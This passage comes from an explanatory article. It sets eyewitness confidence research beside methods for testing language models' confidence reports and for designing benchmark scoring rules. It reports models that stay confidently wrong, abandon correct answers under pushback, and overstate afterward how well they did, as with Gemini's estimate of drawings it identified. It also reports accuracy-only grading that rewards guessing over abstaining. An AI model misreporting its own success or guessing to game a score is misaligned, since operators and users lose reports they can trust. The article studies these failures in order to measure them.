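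An innocent suspect can also look almost exactly like the culprit. When Mickes, Flowe and Wixted used a slightly altered photograph of the culprit as the innocent suspect, identifications made with high confidence were about 70% accurate. This resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's question about the capital of Australia, where the wrong answer feels as right as the correct one.

Police can create such doubles unintentionally. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. McAlister became a suspect because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help. If a sketch or security camera image leads police to a suspect, the fillers should resemble that image too.

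### Police lineups in Houston and Minnesota

Laboratory results might not hold for real witnesses, because volunteers in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison. But in police work, nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, got around this by using witnesses' picks of fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent.

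One study examined 348 double-blind photo lineups that Houston's robbery detectives ran in 2013, all with suspects who were strangers to the witness. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. At high confidence, they picked 72 suspects and 17 fillers. An innocent suspect in a fair lineup should attract about as many picks as any one filler, and each lineup had five fillers. Dividing the 17 filler picks by five gives an estimate of about three picks of innocent suspects, which leaves 69 of the 72, or 96%, correct. The same arithmetic for medium and low confidence combined (42 suspects and 87 fillers) gives 59% accuracy.

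This estimate doesn't require knowing how many suspects were guilty. It is slightly pessimistic, because some of the filler picks must have come from lineups that contained the culprit.

More elaborate models gave similar results. In a signal detection model, estimated accuracy was about 97% for high confidence and 50% for low, and an estimated 35% of the lineups contained a guilty suspect. A simpler model assumes that a witness either recognises the culprit or guesses, and that half the suspects are guilty. Its accuracy estimates were 97%, 87% and 64% for high, medium and low confidence.

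All of these estimates depend on the lineups being fair. The researchers tested 30 lineups by giving 49 people the suspect's description and asking them to find the suspect. They succeeded 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. This suggests the lineups were fair, but the test can't detect a resemblance to the culprit that the description leaves out. If innocent suspects attracted twice as many picks as a typical filler, the estimate for high confidence would fall from 96% to about 91%, or to 86% if they attracted three times as many. In another part of the study, where the officer knew who the suspect was but not where the photograph appeared, the lineups failed the same fairness test.

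Detectives reported evidence of guilt independent of the lineup against 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses picked, but against only 67 of the 130 suspects in lineups where the witness picked nobody. Among the picked suspects, the share with such evidence rose with the witness's confidence, though the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

An earlier study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, found a similar result with much less data. Of 26 quick and completely certain identifications in lineups of strangers, 25 were of the suspect and one was of a filler. Less certain witnesses picked the suspect about 60% of the time. Nobody tested those lineups for fairness.

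### Why signal detection theory predicts the link

Each level of a witness's confidence, like each level in a model's confidence reports, has its own criterion, and the highest requires a very strong match between face and memory. In an example from Wixted and Wells, witnesses identify 37% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones with high confidence, and 13% of guilty and 9% of innocent suspects with low confidence. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, high-confidence identifications are 95% accurate and low-confidence ones 59%. Very few innocent faces produce a strong match, so confidence tracks accuracy even if witnesses can judge only how strong the match feels. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) similarly conclude that memory in general is prone to error but people's judgments of its accuracy are generally good.

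The theory predicts that more confident identifications will be more accurate, but it doesn't predict that witnesses who say "certain" will be right 97% of the time. That depends on their criteria, meaning how familiar a face must seem before they report a given level of confidence. A witness who says "certain" at the first hint of familiarity will often be wrong. Wixted and Wells suggest that people learn where to set their criteria from a lifetime of recognising faces and finding out whether they were right.

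Confidence can become a less reliable guide to accuracy if something makes all the faces seem more familiar and witnesses keep the same criteria. Suppose repeated viewings strengthen the match for guilty and innocent suspects alike, by one standard deviation of the innocent curve. In the example, about 63% of guilty suspects and 15% of innocent ones would then pass the criterion for high confidence. The accuracy of high-confidence identifications would fall from 95% to about 81%, even though the witness could still tell guilty suspects from innocent ones as well as before.

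Confidence can also come from something other than memory. A witness who hears that another witness chose the same person has a reason to feel surer, however well or poorly that person matches their own memory. The theory does not predict that this kind of confidence will track accuracy.

### How confidence becomes contaminated

Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, hesitated over a photo lineup for nearly five minutes before picking Ronald Cotton and saying "I think this is the guy". Everyone in the lineup was a suspect, and the real attacker wasn't in it. The police then told her she had chosen correctly. By the trial in 1985 she was certain, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, she wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" from the beginning.

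Wells and Bradfield studied this effect in an influential 1998 paper. In experiments of this kind, witnesses make a wrong identification, and some of them then hear a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect". When researchers ask how confident they were *at the time of the identification*, the witnesses who heard the remark remember having been much more confident than those who didn't. Most witnesses denied that the feedback had influenced them, but it had influenced them just as much as the others. A 2014 meta-analysis found that feedback increased remembered confidence by about one standard deviation.

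Feedback inflates the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, so confidence becomes less useful for telling them apart. Relabelling confidence levels can correct ordinary overconfidence, but it can't restore this lost difference. Asking witnesses to think back doesn't help either, because the feedback changes what they remember.

People can give feedback without knowing it. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, volunteers ran lineups from a script. The culprit was never in the lineup, but the researchers told some volunteers which person was supposedly the culprit. Witnesses who picked that person were much more confident when the volunteer expected the choice. All the volunteers believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none. A volunteer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't give this kind of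 feedback.

Testing a witness more than once also causes problems. Each time the witness sees the suspect, the face becomes more familiar, and the witness may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. In 2021, Wixted, Wells and Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for work on how memories become distorted, studied witnesses who saw several lineups. UCSB SAGE Center's *Eyewitness Memory is Reliable but the Criminal Justice System is Not* quotes their advice to "test a witness's memory of a suspect only once". Preparing for cross-examination can also make witnesses more confident.

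Wixted and Wells conclude that a witness's confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy only at the first, uncontaminated test, and that juries should ignore confidence expressed later. They treat low confidence at the first test as a warning sign whatever procedure the police used.

### What the DNA exonerations show

Wixted and Wells support this conclusion with the work of Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studied the first 250 people in the United States cleared by DNA evidence after conviction. Witnesses had identified the wrong person in 190 of these cases, and nearly all of these witnesses were certain in court. According to Wixted and Wells, most had been unsure at first.

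Garrett disagrees with this reading. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the 161 cases with trial records. In 34 of them (21%), the witness testified to having been unsure at first. In 64 (40%), the witness had earlier picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 (9%), the witness claimed never to have seen the culprit's face. At least one of these problems appears in 91 of the trials (57%). Records of the other 70 trials don't show whether the witness was sure or unsure at first, because the police rarely noted confidence in those years. Only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure.

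The witnesses who described their early doubts did so months or years later, after plenty of feedback. Research on feedback suggests that others had doubts and forgot them, so 21% is probably too low an estimate of how many had doubts at first. But some may have been certain from the start. The exonerations show that certainty in court is poor evidence, but not how often a witness is certain at the first test and wrong.

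### The share of suspects who are guilty

The 97.1% figure comes from experiments in which about half of the lineups contained the culprit. If fewer suspects are guilty, the same witnesses will be wrong more often. Suppose witnesses make high-confidence identifications of 30% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent ones. If half of 1,000 suspects are guilty, the witnesses make 150 correct identifications and 5 wrong ones, an accuracy of 97%. If only a tenth are guilty, the witnesses make 30 correct identifications and 9 wrong ones, and accuracy drops to 77%.

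The table compares this example with Wetmore and colleagues' data for fair lineups. Wixted and Wells give the results for 80% and 30%, and the others follow from the same ratios.

| Share of suspects who are guilty | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, high confidence | 99% | 97% | 93% | 77% |
| Wetmore and colleagues, high confidence | 98.5% | 94% | 88% | 65% |
| Wetmore and colleagues, low confidence | 94% | 80% | 63% | 30% |

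A witness's confidence matters little when nearly all suspects are guilty, because even a hesitant witness is usually right. It matters much more when few suspects are guilty, although considerable doubt then remains even if the witness is certain.

Nobody knows the real share of lineups that include the culprit, and it probably varies from one police department to another. The Houston model's estimate was 35%. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators said they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. A study of 306 lineups in Northern California found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of them and minimal evidence in another 30%. Wixted and Wells accept that accuracy suffers at every level of confidence once the share falls below about 25%, and they recommend requiring some objective evidence before police put a suspect in a lineup.

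A department can also check its own record by the method used in Houston, since a rise in the number of innocent suspects would produce more confident filler picks. But it has to keep the results, and in a 2012 survey, 37% of American police agencies said they wrote no report of a lineup if the witness didn't identify the suspect.

The share of guilty people changes again before trial. Wixted and Wells give an example with 10,000 confident identifications, of which 98% are right. If all 200 innocent people go to trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty people plead guilty, juries will see 200 innocent defendants and 294 guilty ones, so only about 60% of the confident identifications in those trials will be right. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, and a second set that Wixted and Wells consider gives 96%. In either case, an expert who quotes lineup accuracy to a jury is describing a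 different group of people from those who go to trial.

### The critics and the replies

Berkowitz and colleagues accept that courtroom confidence is unreliable and that low initial confidence is a warning, but they dispute the claim that high initial confidence outweighs everything else in a case. They quote Wixted telling a New York jury in 2019 that confidence at the first test was the most important factor.

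Their most serious objection is that a witness's memory may already have been tested before the first official test. They imagine a shop assistant who is punched by a customer, sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack, and decides he was the attacker. The assistant then picks him from a lineup with high confidence. The police could follow all five rules and still record contaminated confidence. Such cases may be common. In 46% of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses, the innocent person first became a suspect because of something an eyewitness remembered, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street.

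Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence to diagnose the accuracy of an individual identification decision*, accept the strong claims for witnesses as a group, but warn that these claims may mislead a court about a particular witness. Accuracy can differ widely among equally confident witnesses. Berkowitz and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. If that figure applied to suspect identifications, such people could make up at most 7.5% of the confident witnesses in a group that is 97% accurate overall, but a court that applied the 97% figure to one of them would greatly overestimate the chance that the identification was correct.

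Every probability describes a group, so this objection alone doesn't rule out using confidence, but it is a reason to look for more information about the witness. The same 2019 study found that confidence, the speed of the identification and the witness's skill at recognizing faces together predicted accuracy better than confidence alone. Age also matters, because children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, and confidence is less informative in witnesses over 40.

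Critics also note that real lineups often follow some of the five rules and break others. Loftus and Rachel Greenspan asked how courts should interpret such lineups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the debate. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) reply that a strong link between confidence and accuracy under pristine conditions doesn't mean the link exists only under those conditions. The experiments partly support them. In the biased lineups described above, the most confident witnesses were still right 66–80% of the time, which is better than chance but far too low to convict someone on that evidence alone. When Wixted and Wells wrote their review, researchers had measured in some detail how unfair lineups affect high-confidence accuracy, but had done much less to measure the effects of breaking the other four rules.

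Wixted and colleagues wrote in 2018 that errors made with high confidence at the first test appear to be rare in real cases. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that nobody has the data to say so, because no database records how many arrests depend on eyewitnesses or how sure those witnesses were. The Houston study indirectly supports Wixted, but it covers one department and assumes fair lineups. In 2022 the journal *Memory* published a response to the critics, *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*, and a rejoinder from Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus, *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts*. BBC Science Focus, in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, reports that many researchers now back Wixted, while Loftus maintains that Wixted overstates how accurate memory is.

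## Testing whether a model's reported confidence can be trusted

An operator can adapt the rules for police lineups to test a language model's confidence reports, though some rules carry over better than others.

| Rule for a lineup | Test for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Record confidence before any feedback | Take the report with the answer, before anyone replies | Well, because feedback distorts a model's confidence too |
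| The officer doesn't know who the suspect is | Keep hints about the expected answer out of the prompt | Partly, because users write their own prompts |
| The suspect doesn't stand out | Make wrong options as plausible as the right one | Only to multiple-choice questions |
| Warn that the culprit may be absent | Include questions with no right answer | Well, if those questions look ordinary |
| Only one suspect in the lineup | Use questions whose answers the evaluator knows | Better than for witnesses, because the evaluator can spot every wrong answer |
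| Some evidence before the lineup | Test on questions as hard as those in real use | Well, because the same arithmetic applies |

### Feedback, pushback and hints

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how feedback changes a model's confidence. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. A second message then described a fictional language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This other model agreed with Gemma, contradicted it or gave no visible answer. The message also showed or hid Gemma's first answer. The researchers measured confidence using the probabilities Gemma gave the two options, after adjusting them to match its accuracy.

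When Gemma was shown neither advice nor its own first answer, its confidence was right on average. Showing it that answer, still without advice, added no new information, but its confidence was then 21 percentage points too high and it never switched answers. When the first answer was hidden and advice contradicted it, Gemma's confidence in that answer fell 30 points too low. Gemma reacted to contradiction about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have, but to agreement only 1.1 times as strongly.

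Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time contradicts that answer. The odds that the model is right start at 4 to 1. The contradiction multiplies them by 30/70, so the model should now be 63% confident and keep its answer. If its confidence drops 2.6 times as far as it should, it ends up at about 36% and the model switches answers.

A model should generally switch to a source's answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. On a two-option question, a source that is right half the time provides no information and should never cause a switch. But when such a source contradicted Gemma's hidden answer, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For sources that were right 60% and 70% of the time, that cut-off rose to 92% and 96%.

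In an ordinary chat, the model sees both its first answer and the user's objection. In the experiment, the two biases partly cancelled and left Gemma 9 points overconfident, but they may not balance in other settings. GPT-4o showed both biases, and o1-preview also tended to stick to an answer it could see. These models are all old, and stated confidence may behave differently from token probability, so an operator should repeat the test on the model in use. In a simple version, the operator replies to every answer, right or wrong, with the same mild disagreement and asks for a new confidence report. If confidence falls as far for right answers as for wrong ones, the second report is no better than the first at telling them apart.

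These results also call for caution about methods that show a model its own answer and ask the model to judge it. However, Gemma didn't always keep the answer it was shown. In one trivial task, Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as Gemma's own answer. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It is probably less likely to correct an answer when it can't recognize the error.

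Models can stay too confident in a debate. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to about 100%, but Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that both sides remained highly confident. Each debater sees its own earlier arguments, which may have the same effect as seeing its own earlier answer. An operator can run a similar check without an answer key by asking a model, in separate conversations, how confident it is in each of two claims that can't both be true. If the two confidence levels add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high.

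Hints in the question are harder to control. A police force can forbid its officers from hinting, but a user may well write "It opened in 1882, didn't it?" An evaluator can ask each question in three versions (neutral, with the right answer suggested, and with a wrong answer suggested) and compare accuracy at each confidence level. If hints make the confidence reports much less reliable, the live system can restate the question neutrally in a new conversation and use the confidence reported there, which isn't possible with a witness who has already heard the hint.

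### Confidence before and after a task

Confidence estimates can also become less accurate after a task when nobody gives feedback. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, psychologists Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer describe experiments comparing people with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tasks were to predict American football results and Oscar winners, identify drawings from a game of Pictionary, and answer trivia questions whose answers weren't on the internet. Each participant estimated how many questions they would get right, answered them, rated their confidence in each answer, and then estimated how many they had got right.

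People's second estimates were much more accurate than their first, but the models' second estimates were often less accurate. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 12 of 20 drawings, identified one, and then estimated that it had identified about 16.

Oppenheimer's explanation is that people notice how hard a task felt, while models seem to have no such signal. Gemma's results suggest that the model's own answers, which fill the conversation by the end of the task, may also be a cause. Either way, an operator shouldn't rely on a model's summary of how well it did. The ratings for individual questions were somewhat more useful. They were only weakly related to accuracy on most tasks, but the models did slightly better than people. Models and people were about equally overconfident overall, although Claude was sometimes underconfident.

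### Questions with no right answer

A test in which every question has an answer can't show how often a model confidently answers a question that has none. An eyewitness experiment has the same limitation if every lineup contains the culprit, because witnesses never have the chance to identify an innocent suspect in the culprit's place.

Questions about invented people and places are the easiest to write, but they are probably too easy for the model. In 2025, Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. A "can't answer" response is on by default, and a familiar name switches it off. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, but it made up an answer when the researchers artificially turned on the signal for a familiar name. A model can also make up an answer without this interference if it recognises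 a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, naming a famous one he didn't write.

Some test questions should pair a familiar name with a fact that doesn't exist, such as by asking for the title of a book that a well-known physicist never wrote. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can remove the right option from some questions and add "none of these" to all of them. Other questions should leave out a detail that the answer depends on. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes putting 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Where rules differed between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied everywhere.

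The share of unanswerable questions in a test affects how often a model's top-confidence answers are right. Suppose a model gives a correct top-confidence answer to 60% of answerable questions and a wrong one to 2%, and also gives a top-confidence answer to 8% of unanswerable questions. If every question is answerable, 97% of its top-confidence answers are right. The figure falls to 94% if a fifth of the questions are unanswerable, and to 86% if half are. The evaluator should match the share found in real use, or report results for the two kinds of question separately so that others can combine them in any proportion.

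### Accuracy at each confidence level

The next step is to group the answers by stated confidence and plot the share that are right in each group. The questions should be the kind the system will face, because good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Three studies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much calibration can vary.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell generated portraits from real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the models tested a month earlier had been overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, reported 87.5% confidence on average and scored 58.3%. But a match between the averages doesn't prove that each confidence level is accurate. Even among the newer models, confidence was at most 12.4 points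 higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested AI agents on answering questions, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90–100% confidence in almost all of its answers. Models in that study were right far less often than such reports implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found that the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol also greatly overestimated how many of 100 open conjectures in geometry it could settle. But its confidence still gave a useful ranking of the conjectures, so a mathematician could use it to choose which to try first.

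Sometimes a model's confidence doesn't even rank its right answers above its wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to work out an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. For three of the models, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, sending low-confidence answers to a person for review would have misdirected the reviewer. This was one narrow task, but an operator who hadn't plotted the results would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

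Models' reported confidence seems to be especially unreliable when they make predictions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice science questions, but all six models tested were overconfident when they predicted dates or yes-or-no outcomes. In *SciPredict* (2026), models' confidence in their predictions of experimental results didn't separate right predictions from wrong ones, but human experts' ratings of how predictable each result was did track the models' accuracy. For a specialised task, it may therefore be better to have experts decide which questions the model should answer.

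Harder questions can also make a model overconfident even if its confidence reports are as informative as before. Suppose a model gets 80% of the test questions right, and 95% of those it answers with top confidence. The odds of being right are 4 to 1 for all answers and 19 to 1 for top-confidence ones, so a top-confidence report multiplies the odds by 4.75. If the real questions are harder and the model gets only half of them right, the same multiplier gives odds of 4.75 to 1, which means 83% of its top-confidence answers are right. If it gets a quarter of the questions right, 61% of its top-confidence answers are right.

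This calculation assumes that when questions get harder, the model still reports top confidence for the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. It could do better if it adjusted to the harder questions by reporting top confidence less often when it is wrong. Witnesses seem to make this adjustment when they saw the culprit only briefly. An evaluator can check whether a model does by comparing how often it reports top confidence on easy and hard questions.

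Some answers will lack a usable confidence number, as fourteen wrong answers did in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. The evaluator should decide in advance how to handle these, and treating them as abstentions is the safest choice.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known evidence about models' confidence on hard questions comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Models give each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The evaluators group the answers by confidence, square the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the squares and take the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in expected calibration error. For example, two equal-sized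 groups with gaps of 10 and 50 points give an expected calibration error of 30 points, but a score of 36 on this measure.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 |
| Lowest calibration error, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 |
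| Most right answers, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |

The first four rows are from the original paper. The next three are May 2026 results from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the last two are from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Calibration has improved a lot, and only part of the improvement comes from models knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best-calibrated model have almost the same accuracy, but Gemini's calibration error is 51 and the other model's is 20. A model with Gemini's accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 54, so Gemini's reports were barely better than that. Even an error of 20 is too large for an operator to use the reported numbers directly as probabilities.

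The early figures exaggerate how badly calibrated models are in general, because the organisers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, of which 100 are wrong. On a benchmark of only those 100 questions, it would report 90% confidence and always be wrong. Newer models make different mistakes, so the filter affects them less, and part of the improvement from 89 to 20 may come from this rather than from better confidence reports.

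Errors in the answer key also distort measured calibration. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the benchmark's 2,500 questions. The experts confirmed only 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. With the corrections, calibration error fell from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6. On questions where the experts had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because many of the confident answers originally marked wrong were right. The real effect may be somewhat smaller, since the experts used AI models' answers as supporting evidence when they made corrections.

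### Errors made with high confidence

Abstention thresholds can't remove the errors a model makes with its highest confidence. In the experiment on confidence scales described earlier, 21% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with 100% confidence were wrong, and these made up roughly two thirds of all its errors.

If a share a of the answers in the top confidence group are right, giving them raises the score only when the error penalty L is below a/(1 − a). For an accuracy of 79%, the limit is about 3.8. At L = 9, each answer that Gemini gave with 100% confidence would lose 1.1 points on average, so the operator would do better by having the model abstain on every question.

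Some confident errors repeat false beliefs that are common in the training text. Others occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's "can't answer" response. More surprisingly, some occur even though the model has learned the right answer. *HACK* (2025) reports high certainty in 9% to 43% of fabrications where the model had learned the right answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that these high-certainty errors recurred in different settings and that existing methods did little to prevent them.

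These percentages are shares of a particular kind of error, not of all answers, so they don't show how often a user will encounter such an error. In the study of authors' ages, the models that made the most severe errors reported 73–88% confidence, so a 75% threshold would have let many of those errors through. The only general way to find out how often a given system makes such errors is to check its most confident answers.

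The evaluator should also look for patterns in the confident errors. If most of them concern legal citations, the operator can send those questions to a database or a person, whatever confidence the model reports. Rare errors are harder to find. If one answer in 1,000 is a confident error, a check of 300 answers has about a 26% chance of including at least one.

### Where models differ from witnesses

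An evaluator can restart a model from a clean state as often as necessary, whereas the police can't erase a witness's memory of an earlier lineup. The evaluator can therefore ask the model the same question with and without a hint, or ask it twenty times to see how much the reported confidence varies. If something in one conversation distorts the model's confidence, the distortion doesn't carry over to the next.

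A clean start doesn't undo the effects of training, however. A model's confidence report is text it learned to produce, and training can change the report without changing how much the model knows. Kumaran found that these reports are better at predicting whether a model will later stand by its answer than whether the answer is right. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16 across 46 comparisons on eight models, even though the models stated their confidence before learning they would have to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

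Some difference is to be expected, because a choice made by applying a threshold to confidence will follow confidence closely. So Kumaran took the models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly measure how ready the model is to stand by an answer. Training that rewards assured answers could presumably raise that readiness without making the answers more accurate.

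A witness's mistake usually affects one case, but a model that is confidently wrong about a tax deadline may give the same wrong date to everyone who asks. An evaluation that counts each distinct question once can miss this. For example, if a model gets 97% of distinct questions right at top confidence, but one of its errors is on a question that makes up 5% of the traffic, users will see an accuracy of at most 95%. Sampling test questions in proportion to how often users ask them corrects for this.

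When a model repeats an error, a single correction can help every user. But the provider may also change the model for every user at once, and answers can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented old policies and figures as current. A test result is therefore valid only for one version of the model and for a limited time.

### How many answers to check

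Suppose an operator wants evidence that at least 95% of a model's top-confidence answers are right. The table gives pass marks that a group of answers with a true accuracy of 95% or less would meet at most one time in twenty. The last two columns show how often a group with higher true accuracy would pass.

| Top-confidence answers checked | Errors allowed | Passes if true accuracy is 97% | Passes if true accuracy is 98% |
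|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 30% |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 37% | 70% |
| 311 | 9 | 54% | 90% |

A model can pass with 59 answers if none is wrong, but most models that should pass would fail such a short test. About 300 answers is a more sensible minimum. If the model gives top confidence to 30% of its answers, the evaluator needs about 1,040 questions to get 311 top-confidence answers.

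The operator should use a separate set of questions to decide what counts as top confidence before looking at these answers. Someone who tests ten unreliable prompts and keeps any that pass has up to a 40% chance of accepting at least one.

An operator can rely on a model's confidence reports for a particular use if:

- The model gives each report with its answer, before any reply, and the test uses the same prompt, settings and model version as the live system.
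- The test questions come from real traffic and include a realistic share that have no right answer.
- The top-confidence answers pass the accuracy test, for example with no more than 9 errors in 311. An accuracy of 95% is enough only if the error penalty is 19 or less.
- Accuracy falls as stated confidence falls, and the model reports top confidence less often on harder questions.
- Each important type of question passes separately. Types that fail go to another source or a person.
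- Top-confidence answers still meet the target when users include hints or push back, or the system takes its reports in a new, neutral conversation.
- Someone has reread the confident errors to find mistakes in the answer key and topics on which the model is often wrong.
- The operator repeats the test when the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.

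## Writing the scoring rule of an evaluation

While an operator chooses an error penalty for one system, whoever designs an evaluation chooses one for every model tested, often without meaning to. Developers then use the evaluation's scores to decide which methods to keep and which models to release. If the penalty is zero, abstaining can only lower a model's score.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

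Most evaluations give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores more than zero on average, while abstaining scores zero. In the terms used earlier, L is 0, the correctness threshold is 0%, and the best criterion is to answer everything.

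How much a model gains by guessing depends on the questions. Suppose it knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and has no idea about the other 400. It scores 60% if it abstains on the rest and about 70% if it guesses. If the 400 unknown questions ask for people's birthdays instead, guessing adds about one right answer and 399 fabrications, but still raises accuracy slightly.

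The two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA in the first section show this effect. o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, by 20.6% to 16.0%, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers (76.8% against 20.8%). Deducting 0.09 points for each error would reverse the order. A penalty of 0.05 is enough with the slightly different figures OpenAI published for the same pair in 2025. With a penalty of one point (L = 1), both models score below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would score higher than either.

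Kalai and colleagues also checked how common this kind of grading is in ten evaluations from four well-known leaderboards, as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench. In SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may well score below a fabrication.

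Ten evaluations are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The survey is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so accuracy on one benchmark doesn't by itself determine whether a developer releases a model.

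### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty. They call a question *open rubric* if it includes the number of points earned or lost for an error or an abstention, and *closed rubric* if it doesn't. For a penalty of L = 1, the question would end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For L = 0, the note would tell the model to make its best guess.

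Under a closed rubric, a cautious model and a bold one may judge their chances equally well but assume different penalties. Their scores then depend partly on whose assumption matches the grader's. By stating the penalty, an open rubric removes this luck. It also lets a developer make a model more cautious without lowering its accuracy score, because the model can still guess when told to. When Kalai and colleagues had each of four frontier models abstain whenever two of its own answers disagreed, accuracy fell under the closed rubric, but scores rose at every stated penalty above zero.

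An evaluator can state the rule as a penalty for errors or as an equivalent reward for abstaining. To convert a score from the penalty version to the reward version, multiply it by 1 − t and add t. When the penalty L is 3, the threshold t is 75%, so scores of 1, 0 and −3 for right answers, abstentions and errors become 1, 0.75 and 0. The conversion doesn't change how models rank. A small test by Kalai and colleagues suggested that models do about equally well with either version.

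OpenAI's September 2025 preprint of this work pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives a penalty of 3. Anyone copying the preprint's wording should correct this mismatch. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, so a model that followed the stated threshold would abstain on some questions it should have answered.

### Four kinds of scoring rule

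| Scoring rule | Best policy for the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (L = 0) | Answer everything | Fabrications cost nothing |
| Net score (L = 1) | Answer when more than 50% likely to be right | The same penalty for every use |
| Several stated penalties | Answer above each stated threshold | Needs a separate run for each penalty |
| Proper scoring rule | State the true probability of being right | Doesn't test whether the model abstains |

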